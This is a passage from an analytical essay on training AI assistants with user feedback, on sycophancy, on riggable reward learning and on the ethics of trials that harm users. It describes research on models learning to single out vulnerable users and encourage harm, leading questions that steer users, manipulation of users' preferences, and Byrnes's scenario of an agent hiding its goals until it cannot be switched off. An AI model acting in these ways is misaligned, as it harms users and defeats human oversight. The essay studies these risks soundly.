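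Real people seeking help would often reward an honest warning, so Williams and colleagues repeated the last experiment with a mixed population. Most of the simulated users now approved of sound advice, and as few as 2 per cent rewarded encouragement to do harm. The model learned to identify this minority from the background information it received about each user. It encouraged them to do harm and behaved properly with everyone else. This earned the most approval, because treating all users alike would have displeased one group or the other.

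Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the drug and theft conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training worked better. This stopped the lies in the booking case, but the model being trained then learned to talk people out of booking at all. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none at all when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

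The main limitation is that the researchers decided in advance what susceptible users would reward. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find such users if they exist, but not how many there are or how well a model could recognise them from an ordinary conversation. Williams and colleagues did not run a trial on real users, partly because a trial that might encourage someone's drug use would be hard to justify.

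Later work with real conversations has filled part of this gap. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, which could distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate. So some users do reward replies that may be bad for them. Since nobody showed these users a safer reply to the same message, we can't tell which they would have preferred.

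There is also evidence that models respond to who is asking. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or doubt. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by almost 7 percentage points. Neither study caught a deployed model learning from feedback to single out vulnerable people. That has been shown only in simulations, although real products do use both training on feedback and user profiles.

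Some users may also give feedback in bad faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small number of malicious ratings from people with no special access was enough to make a model give other users false information.

### Learning from what people write back

A thumbs-down does not explain what was wrong, but the user's next message often does. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on that message and use no ratings. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers with a full sentence, and the user repeats the instruction. The method then puts the complaint in front of the same model and measures how likely each part of the original answer would have been if the model had known about the complaint from the start. For each token, the training signal is

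$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here π is the agent policy, *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the token in question and *y<sub><i</sub>* is the tokens before it. If knowing about the complaint cuts a token's probability from 60 to 6 per cent, the signal is the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the user simply changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly the same and the signal is close to zero.

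The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real conversations that contained useful feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. When they used randomly chosen conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and performance on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85 per cent of comparisons.

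Written replies could include complaints that the café assistant's makers had not planned for, such as that nobody had asked for a verdict. But the model itself would interpret those complaints, and today's assistants tend to give way when people object. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 open checkpoints from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when someone objects was largely absent from base models, which have only learned to predict text. It appeared in every checkpoint that had been trained further to become an assistant. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of those models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

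This could be a serious problem for learning from follow-ups. Suppose the woman with the café replies to a frank answer with "Why are you being so negative?" If the model would back down in response, it will assign a lower probability to its original warning about the rent after reading her reply. Training then removes the warning from its first reply to the next person, even though that person never objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself distinguish good signals from harmful ones. They suggest developers might put principles for interpreting feedback in the prompt that contains the user's message.

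Claude was also more sycophantic in real use when users pushed back. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader judged 9 per cent of these sycophantic. The rate was higher for conversations about relationships (25 per cent) and spirituality (38 per cent). It was 18 per cent when users pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when they didn't.

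Anthropic's response used feedback from users to learn where to look for sycophancy, but did not use their approval as a reward in training. The company wrote artificial relationship problems based on the ways people push back, had Claude answer them, and trained it on grades that a separate copy of Claude gave the answers for following the company's written principles. To check the result, Anthropic had new models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. Another Claude model did the grading, however, and Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two versions.

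### What a reaction leaves out

A thumbs-up or a kept edit shows that a reply suited the person who received it. This is useful evidence about whether code runs or an answer is too long, but much weaker evidence about whether advice is good.

The clearest omission from users' ratings is harm that comes later. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which people sent an AI-drafted message and regretted it received thumbs-ups at well below the average rate. But the researchers could identify these cases only because people returned to the same conversation and said so. Where users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings were above average, presumably because the users did not yet know it was false. Developers can try to account for later harm by simulating outcomes before they ask for a rating, but the rating is then only as good as the simulation.

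People may follow advice without benefiting from it, so their willingness to act on it is an imperfect sign of its value, even if it seems a stronger one than a click. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the first group said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. The advice may still have been useful, since a single conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, and the measure would miss a narrower benefit such as money saved. But a system rewarded whenever people followed its advice would have looked very successful in this trial.

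A reply may also harm someone other than the person who rates it. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about conflicts. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated it higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. That person can't rate the reply, and neither can the café owner's husband, who may have put his own savings into the lease.

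Even when only the user is affected, approval does not show whether the user was right to be pleased. People often like agreement because the model has agreed with something true, and training should not remove that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three datasets of human preferences. They measured the gap between how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, the gap was 8.6 percentage points overall. It was largest, at 23.4 points, for moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, where an adviser ought to disagree.

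In Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative, at −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project gathers judgements may explain part of the difference. Arena voters may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment set out to study people's values and may have led annotators to judge with those in mind. Clicking a thumbs-up button is more like voting in Arena than judging answers for Community Alignment.

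## Can an AI bias what it learns about its own goals?

If a reaction in the first minute is weak evidence of whether advice was good, developers could instead reward an assistant for what happens afterwards. David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to build future AI largely on this idea. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that most current training relies on "prejudgement". For example, an expert approves a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the assistant cannot discover a strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate.

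They would use *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences, such as a person's resting heart rate or exam results. People's feedback can also count if they give it after the event. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of around a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

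### A goal that users keep correcting

No single measurement captures what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose learning at two levels. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve her fitness. At the lower level, a reward function combines her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a score, which the agent learns to raise. At the upper level, she occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and her reports change which measurements the reward function uses and how it combines them. If the score weights steps too heavily and the agent has her walking until her knees hurt, her complaint should reduce that weight. Because the measurements arrive all day, a few complaints can guide a lot of learning.

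Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward function long before then, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games those goals. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

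The proposal partly answers the earlier worry that a system with only one value has nothing to check it against, because the system can check its measurements against the user's satisfaction. But it has no check on her satisfaction, and Silver and Sutton note that one could view such feedback as the agent's single overall objective, so the same worry applies to her satisfaction.

### When repair stops working

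In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, but thinks this plan for controlling it would fail. He grants that trial and error works today. If an agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles collecting points, its programmers can switch it off, change the scoring and train it again. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because the model did nothing to prevent it.

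An agent that planned well enough, however, would treat its programmers' repairs as an obstacle and plan for them. It might hide its goals until nobody could switch it off. Clumsy early attempts to hide them might not warn developers, because Byrnes expects developers to train this behavior away and think they have solved the problem.

Byrnes also argues that knowing what people want does not make an agent care about it. If you see Ahmed queueing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get some yourself, but you have a reason to join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Hunters can understand an animal's wishes very well and still kill it. Byrnes thinks most people care about each other because of innate social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function. Railton's moral machine would also have to give people's goals weight for their own sake, and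 if Byrnes is right, it would not learn to do so just by learning to model their inner states.

Without it, an agent rewarded for a user's step count might strap her tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for her satisfaction might pressure her into saying she is satisfied. Byrnes argues that the upper level would not help if every reward function it could choose would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous.

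All this concerns agents that do not yet exist. They would get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, keep learning as they act, and plan far better than the systems of 2025. Byrnes exempts the language models of 2025. They learned mostly by imitating human text and picked up ordinary human decency from it, so he thinks their kindness is probably real. This reasoning applies less as reinforcement learning shapes more of a model's behaviour, and he already saw small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour in models trained that way.

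One commenter suggested that Silver could reply that developers will have time to iterate before any AI is capable of catastrophe. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution they could reach by iterating, but he guesses that it does, since some people are both very capable and kind.

Another commenter thought that ordinary human feedback would fix Byrnes's examples. A user forced to exercise would complain while the agent was still too weak to silence her, and the agent's values would form during that period. The commenter thought the agent was more likely to learn a goal that fits all the feedback so far but fails in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes replied that capable learners move beyond their early lessons, just as a chess program that first learns not to lose its queen later learns when to sacrifice it. An agent that keeps learning would also correct most of its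 misunderstandings after acting on them, unless the action was irreversible.

A third argued that companies will have to solve much of the problem to make their systems useful, because an AI that games its rewards will also write convincing but wrong research papers. Byrnes thinks companies could avoid having to solve it by using a reward button that a person presses only after seeing that the job is done, for instance when the money is in the bank. This would make the AI profitable without making it care about anyone, but it would work only until the AI could seize the button.

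But he accepts that the button would not produce good alignment research, because bad arguments about alignment can persuade people. The same limit applies to moral learning. The woman with the café can check her bank balance, but the assistant might talk her into believing that it treated her well.

### Asking for the easier answer

An agent need not resist its programmers to distort what it learns. It may only have to choose how to ask. Suppose the café assistant must find out whether the woman wants encouragement (goal A) or a search for problems (goal B). Encouragement is easier, so the assistant can expect to score 10 if A becomes its goal and only 2 if B does. A neutral question is equally likely to produce either answer, and is therefore worth

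$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2=6.$$

A leading question, such as "You'd like some encouragement, wouldn't you?", always produces A but loses 1 point because it is slightly annoying, so it scores 10 − 1 = 9. An assistant that maximises its expected final score will ask the leading question.

More generally, if a neutral question would produce A with probability *p*, the question is worth 2 + 8*p*, and the assistant will lead the user whenever doing so loses it fewer than 8(1 − *p*) points. It would give up to 4 points at even odds, and up to 7.2 if only one user in ten would freely ask for encouragement. The incentive to lead people is therefore strongest when they are most likely to want the harder thing.

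Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a learning process *riggable*. Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent did and saw, and *P*(*R* | *h*) the probability that the process then gives to reward function *R*. If the agent follows agent policy π, the reward function it ends up with is, on average,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R.$$

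The process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every agent policy, from any point the agent might have reached. The assistant's process is riggable because the neutral question gives an even mixture of A and B, while the leading one gives only A.

A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. Here the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about them:

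$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

where μ stands for a way the world might be. If the assistant learned like this, the leading question would be useless. It would know that everyone says yes, so the answer would leave it at even odds. If pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing, the best it could then do is to encourage her and hope, for an expected score of 5 − 1 = 4. The neutral question is still worth 6, so it would ask that.

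Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who will become a banker (worth 10) or a doctor (worth 1), depending on what a parent says:

- If the parents agree, and the child does not know on what, asking either one only reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the odds are even whichever one the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career, so the child can still influence it.
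- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can simply pick the answer, and the process is riggable. Even if asking the mother costs a point by both standards, the child will ask her, since 9 beats 1.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no one can expect honest evidence to shift their beliefs in a direction they chose beforehand. The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function if they allow enough possible worlds. Some of those worlds have odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, so the result does not show that an unriggable agent is learning what anyone wants.

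Their chess example shows how badly this can go. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

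Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on the career problem in a small grid, with money worth 10, a stethoscope worth 1, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. They counted the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say doctor, the agent with the riggable process learned never to ask. Without an answer, it gave each career a weight of one half, so it went for the money and expected 4.9 points. By the correct standard it scored −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Similarly, an assistant that suspects its users want criticism could score highest, by its own estimate, if it didn't ask them.

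One remedy is to tie the goal to something the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour can write in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead what someone *would have* written if the agent had never been switched on. Armstrong and colleagues show that this method can make any such learning process uninfluenceable. In the café example, the goal would be what the woman would have asked for if she had never talked to the assistant. The assistant would have to estimate this, and could do so badly.

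Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for Silver and Sutton, who rely on such changes to keep correcting the reward function. To prevent the agent from influencing the process, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking", which leaves them less room to fix their mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

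The theory assumes an agent that knows how answers become goals and plans accordingly. Training can have a similar effect without any planning if it reinforces whichever phrasing happened to get more reward, much as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Developers can easily guard against this for a single question by writing it themselves and deciding when the assistant must ask it. A long conversation is harder to protect because almost any remark could lead the user toward a particular answer.

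### When the person changes

A person may answer even a perfectly neutral question differently next year, partly because of what the assistant has done since. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to increase her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries achieved this better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

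Carroll and colleagues model this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the AI's actions change that state. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so he scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

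Treating Bob's original preferences as final would protect him, but it fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A character named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he will hate it once he becomes one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

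| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems right | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The AI gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The AI should gain nothing by changing later wishes | It can lock in old preferences, or make someone like Derek miserable |
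| The person as they would have become without the AI | It allows for natural growth | The AI gets no credit for helping people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | The AI has no reason to invest in changing anyone | Clickbait still pays, and the AI cannot plan ahead |
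| One version of the person, chosen as correct | It gives a clear standard | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as with no AI | No version of the person loses | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Recommendation systems that add up clicks come close to the first answer. Chatbots are usually trained on people's comparisons of finished replies, which resembles the second. This would help explain why chatbots flatter, since the model is rewarded for whatever wins the judge over by the end.

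Shortening the AI's planning horizon does not remove the problem. A short horizon leaves less time for slow manipulation to succeed, and would have saved Bob. But it also makes the AI miss delayed harms that a longer horizon would reveal, such as when clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later.

The last answer in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, which could cover some teaching or therapy. It permits nothing for Bob, because his original self objects to any exposure. They point out that the scores alone don't show which version of him deserves more trust. The scores could be the same if the AI were introducing Bob to opera, which he hated at first and then came to love, and many people would think it had done him a favour.

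These tiny examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. In them, the AI already knows people's preferences and how these change, so better information would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

The makers of the café assistant face the same choice when they design a trial. They can ask users about frankness beforehand and trust their earlier selves, or ask a year later and trust their later ones. If they do both and the answers agree, they don't have to decide which self is the better judge. If the answers differ, they return to Dewey's question of whether people have a reason for the new preference, such as frank warnings that kept proving wrong.

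## When is moral knowledge worth the harm of a trial?

Suppose the makers of the café assistant have decided whose judgement will count, and accept that people's reactions to frank replies could teach them about frankness as well as about people. They still need a reason to run the trial, because they currently think frank replies will probably leave people worse off.

Decision theorists have a standard way to measure how much information about facts is worth, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply it to moral information in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The information is worth the difference between how well you expect to choose with it and without it. An answer that could not change your choice is therefore worth nothing.

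### The class in butchery

Popper and Hänni illustrate the idea with someone who cannot decide whether animals matter morally. She gives even odds to two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts the welfare of animals as well as humans and one that counts only human welfare. She can toss a coin to decide whether to be a vegan or an omnivore for life. Or she can pay $100 for a class in which she will butcher and cook a chicken and, they stipulate, learn which theory is right.

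A vegan life is worth 1,000,000 on both theories. An omnivorous life is worth nothing if animals matter and 2,000,000 if they don't, and paying the fee costs 100. (Popper and Hänni's draft attaches these figures to the wrong theories and misprints the average value of the class as 149,900.)

| | If animals matter | If only humans matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
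| Take the class | 999,900 | 1,999,900 | 1,499,900 |

Picking a diet outright, without the coin, also averages 1,000,000. So the class beats anything she could do without it by 499,900.

There is a tempting argument against the class. It gives her an even chance of ending up with either diet, just as the coin does, and leaves her $100 poorer, so by the standards of either theory it comes out 100 worse. The mistake is to let each theory judge the cases in which it is false. If animals matter, she will become a vegan, and it makes no difference how the other theory would have rated that. Popper and Hänni's rule, *maximising expected objective value*, avoids the mistake:

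$$V(a)=\sum_i P(t_i)\,V_i(a\mid t_i)$$

Here *P*(*t<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that theory *t<sub>i</sub>* is right, and *V<sub>i</sub>*(*a* | *t<sub>i</sub>*) is the value of action *a* by that theory's standards if the theory is right.

They take the rule partly from the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell. But Russell (2021) also found, in *The Value of Normative Information*, that anyone who thinks risk aversion might be rational, and who always welcomes free moral information, must sometimes refuse free *factual* information. In his example, a man can keep a sure 23 or take a gamble that depends on two coin tosses. On a risk-averse theory the gamble is worth 22, so he should decline it. If he learned how the first coin had landed, the gamble would be worth either 24 or 32, and he would accept it in both cases. He should therefore avoid finding out. A trial of frank replies would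 yield both facts and moral information, so even a harmless trial would not be welcome on every reasonable view of risk.

The butchery calculation counts only the class fee, but if animals matter, the class also harms a chicken. Including that harm would not change the result unless the chicken's death counted for nearly as much as a whole vegan life. Still, the calculation is easy to accept because the learner seems to be the only one who loses anything.

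### Why early trials are worth more

In another version, she has 10,000 days to live and chooses her diet by coin flip every day until she takes the class. The right diet is worth 100 a day more than the wrong one, and she already gets it half the time, so knowing the answer gains her 50 a day on average. (The draft uses 100, which would be right only if the flip always gave her the wrong diet.) A class on day *T* is therefore worth up to 50(10,000 − *T*), which is 500,000 at the start, 250,000 halfway through and 500 with ten days left.

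This favours testing a value while a product is new, since the answer will guide more decisions. The fee in the example is fixed, but a real trial may become safer or more conclusive as developers learn what can go wrong. Waiting can then be better, if the improvement outweighs the harm from the decisions they get wrong in the meantime.

### A million conversations

Suppose the assistant's makers think there is a 0.3 chance that frank replies are better than reassuring ones. If they are, each frank reply is better by 1 unit, and if they aren't, each is worse by 1. A frank reply is then 0.4 units worse on average (0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4), so without more information the makers would reassure everybody. They expect a million conversations, and they consider sending frank replies in 10,000 of them, which we can suppose would settle the question. The trial has an expected harm of 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000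 units. There is a 0.3 chance that it leads them to give better, frank replies in the other 990,000 conversations, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 990,000 = 297,000 units.

It is hard to find assumptions under which the trial's expected harm exceeds its expected good. The trial would still be worth running if frank replies did 42 times as much harm when wrong as good when right. If the harm and good were equal, a conclusive trial of *n* conversations out of *N* would be worth running whenever the chance that frankness is better exceeds *n*/(*N* + *n*). That threshold is about 1 per cent here, and one in 50,000 for a service with 500 million conversations.

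Critics of this reasoning see that as a reason not to rely on the sum alone. A method that approves almost every trial is little help in choosing between them. It also permits more harm to each participant as the company grows, although having more customers doesn't seem to entitle a company to treat any of them worse. The 0.3 is also the makers' own guess, which they could easily raise if they wanted to run the trial.

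The sum also needs a common scale for the two views. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* points out that adding up rewards from rival moral theories is simple once they share a scale, but that it is often unclear how to construct one. The butchery case hardly depends on the scale, because the class wins in both columns, even if we multiply either one by ten. The assistant's trial wins only if frankness is right, in which case it gains 1,000,000. If reassurance is right, it loses 10,000 and gains nothing. To weigh those results, the makers must already have decided how hurt feelings compare with lost savings, which is much of what they disagree about.

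### When the answer may be wrong

No real trial is conclusive. If this one gives the right result with probability *r*, whichever practice is better, the later gain is 990,000 × (*r* − 0.7). Before subtracting the harm of the trial, the gain is 198,000 if the trial is 90 per cent reliable and 49,500 if it is 75 per cent reliable. At 70 per cent the gain is zero, because a result in favour of frankness would be as likely to be wrong as right, and the makers would have no reason to act on it.

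MacAskill and colleagues found a similar cutoff in a different case. The head of a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or a campaign to free hens from cages, and she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that hens matter enough to make the campaign far better. Knowing for certain whether they do would be worth $3.7 million to her. An answer from moral philosophy would be worth about $2.3 million if it were 90 per cent reliable, and about $300,000 if it were 75 per cent reliable. At 70 per cent it would again be worth nothing, because she would buy the nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

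Users' same-day ratings could easily fall below the 70 per cent line because users are biased against bad news, and then no number of users would make the trial worth running. Just above the line, a large enough number of users would. At 71 per cent, the expected gain is 9,900, which is more than the harm of the trial.

A correct answer may also apply to very few situations. Popper and Hänni concede that telling Alice the truth about her dress might not teach you how to treat Bridget, let alone when to lie about anything else. They recommend aiming each experiment at a specific claim. They also think people need few experiments because they already have a broad moral understanding to adjust, much as developers can adapt a trained AI model to a new task with relatively little data. That argument is more convincing for someone who reflects on each case than for a company that averages ratings.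 What the makers learn from café owners may not apply to the man who plans to stop taking his medicine, and they should leave his conversations out of the 990,000. Even so, the benefit of a conclusive trial would equal its harm once its lesson applied to about 13,300 later conversations.

### The price of finding a rare harm

An average can improve while a few people suffer badly, so the makers would want to know whether a new version makes a serious harm, such as a mental health crisis, more common. A trial on people can detect this only if some of them experience that harm, and we can estimate how many.

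Put *n* people in each of two groups. A fraction *p*₁ of the people who use the old version suffer the harm, and a larger fraction *p*₂ of those who use the new one. When both fractions are small, chance makes the observed difference between the groups vary by about √((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*), its standard error. Researchers commonly ask for 5 per cent significance, meaning that a harmless change would cause a false alarm one time in twenty, and 80 per cent power, meaning that they would detect a real increase of this size four times in five. To meet both standards, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

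$$p_2-p_1=2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2}{n}},\quad\text{so}\quad n=\frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The number of extra people harmed in the test group is *n*(*p*₂ − *p*₁), which is

$$\frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{p_2-p_1}.$$

If the new version doubles the risk, *p*₂ = 2*p*₁ and the formula gives 7.84 × 3, or about 24 extra victims. The original rate cancels out, so this number is the same for rarer harms, although the trial must be larger. A harm that normally affects one person in 1,000 requires about 23,500 people in each group, and one that affects one in 100,000 requires about 2.35 million. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 165 extra victims, and detecting a tenfold increase about 10.

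Whether harming 24 people is too much depends on what the company would do without the trial. If OpenAI released an untested update to everyone, and it doubled the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent, another 560,000 people would be affected. A trial with 33,600 people in each group would probably have detected the problem before the release. But if the company would otherwise have left the product unchanged, those 24 people would have suffered for an improvement that might not exist.

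### Wronging some people to treat others better

People with a strict view of duty object to this. Popper and Hänni describe their own proposal as a trolley problem, in which the experimenter's future conduct is the trolley heading for many victims and a moral experiment diverts it onto someone nearer. Many people think diverting it would be wrong, however many victims that would spare. Scheffler (1985) called rules of this kind "agent-centred restrictions", which are sometimes wrong to break even when doing so would mean fewer breaches of the same rule overall. He saw an air of paradox in this, since it seems odd to forbid an act so firmly and yet not allow it when it would reduce the number of such acts.

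A common defence of moral constraints, described in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019), is that a constraint against killing gives each person a reason not to kill, not a reason to minimise killing. That would explain why you may not kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five. Popper and Hänni reply that a moral experiment is different because the experimenter would also commit the later wrongs herself, so she either does some harm now or allows herself to do more later. Philosophers who believe in such constraints disagree about this case. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* holds that people even have a duty to violate some rights now if that is the only way to keep themselves from later violating more rights that are at least as important.

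An opponent can answer that morality is about what you do *now*, and that if you foresee doing wrong tomorrow, you should just not do it. But the experimenter doesn't know which of her future acts will be wrong, so she can't decide to avoid them. Popper and Hänni also suggest a gentler approach, in which someone takes on an unfamiliar responsibility, such as running a local club. She will probably make more moral mistakes there and learn from them, without ever choosing an act she believes to be worse.

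These replies work fairly well against the worry about keeping one's own hands clean, but much less well against the complaint of a stranger who loses something in the trial. He objects that the company used him, and he doesn't care which company would have committed the later wrongs. In the assistant's case, there is also a 70 per cent chance that there are no later wrongs to prevent, because reassurance was right all along. The company also cannot take the gentler route if it deliberately assigns people to replies that it expects to be worse. The nearest equivalent would be to release the version it thinks best and watch what happens.

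Much depends on whether the people a trial harms are also the people who benefit from it. Suppose the million conversations belong to 10,000 regular users, with 100 each. If every user gets one frank reply, each can expect to lose 0.4 in the trial and gain 29.7 afterwards. If 100 users get nothing but frank replies, each of them can expect to lose 40, while the others gain about 30 each. The total is the same, but most people would find the first trial much easier to defend. It resembles the honest remark to Alice, who is briefly hurt and may get better treatment from her friend for years. But the woman with the café signs only one lease, and later frank replies about her emails will not make up for bad advice about it.

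Some believers in constraints allow exceptions when the stakes are very high. Christa Johnson explains this moderate view with examples in which it is wrong to kill a healthy person to save five patients, but permissible to kill a bystander to save millions. A moderate could accept a harmful trial if it might prevent a disaster. But the assistant's 297,000 units are mostly small improvements to ordinary conversations, and it is doubtful that any number of those would justify ruining someone.

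### Who pays and who learns

Popper and Hänni want society to encourage moral experiments, not just permit them, because moral information is a public good that people would otherwise undersupply. Suppose fifty companies each have 20,000 conversations instead of one company having a million. A trial of 10,000 conversations would bring a company's users a loss of 4,000 and an expected gain of only 3,000, so no company would run it for its own users' sake. If one did and published the result, the expected gain for users across all fifty companies would be 297,000.

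Governments pay for some public goods directly and use patents to encourage others. Neither approach seems to suit moral experiments, so Popper and Hänni mainly propose punishing people less for wrongs they commit during one, and providing places where mistakes have minor consequences. They acknowledge that authorities would struggle to judge which experiments deserve leniency, and that an admired experimenter might make a wrong seem normal.

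The example of the fifty companies assumes that a company counts harm to its users as its own loss. If the users bear the harm and the company keeps the profit, it may run too many trials instead of too few. Leniency would make this worse, because it reduces the experimenter's penalty without helping the victim. The argument also fails for a company that keeps its results secret, since outsiders learn nothing from its trials. At most, the argument supports subsidies for trials with public results, and compensation for the people harmed would be a more natural subsidy than lighter punishment.

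For AI and other new fields, Popper and Hänni would also wait longer than governments do now before legislating. They would consider dropping some ethics reviews or, "perhaps better", having reviewers take into account the moral information that an experiment could produce. The second idea is much more modest. A reviewer who had to consider what people could learn from a trial would also notice when they could learn nothing, as with a trial that is only 70 per cent reliable.

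The 10,000-day example helps explain why they make an exception for anything that raises the risk of an existential catastrophe. Information is valuable because it can improve later decisions, and a catastrophe could leave no later decisions to make. Their advice to experiment intensely with AI before the stakes rise depends on being able to tell which experiments are small enough to be safe, and an update that reaches 500 million people a week is large by ordinary standards.

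### Acting or asking

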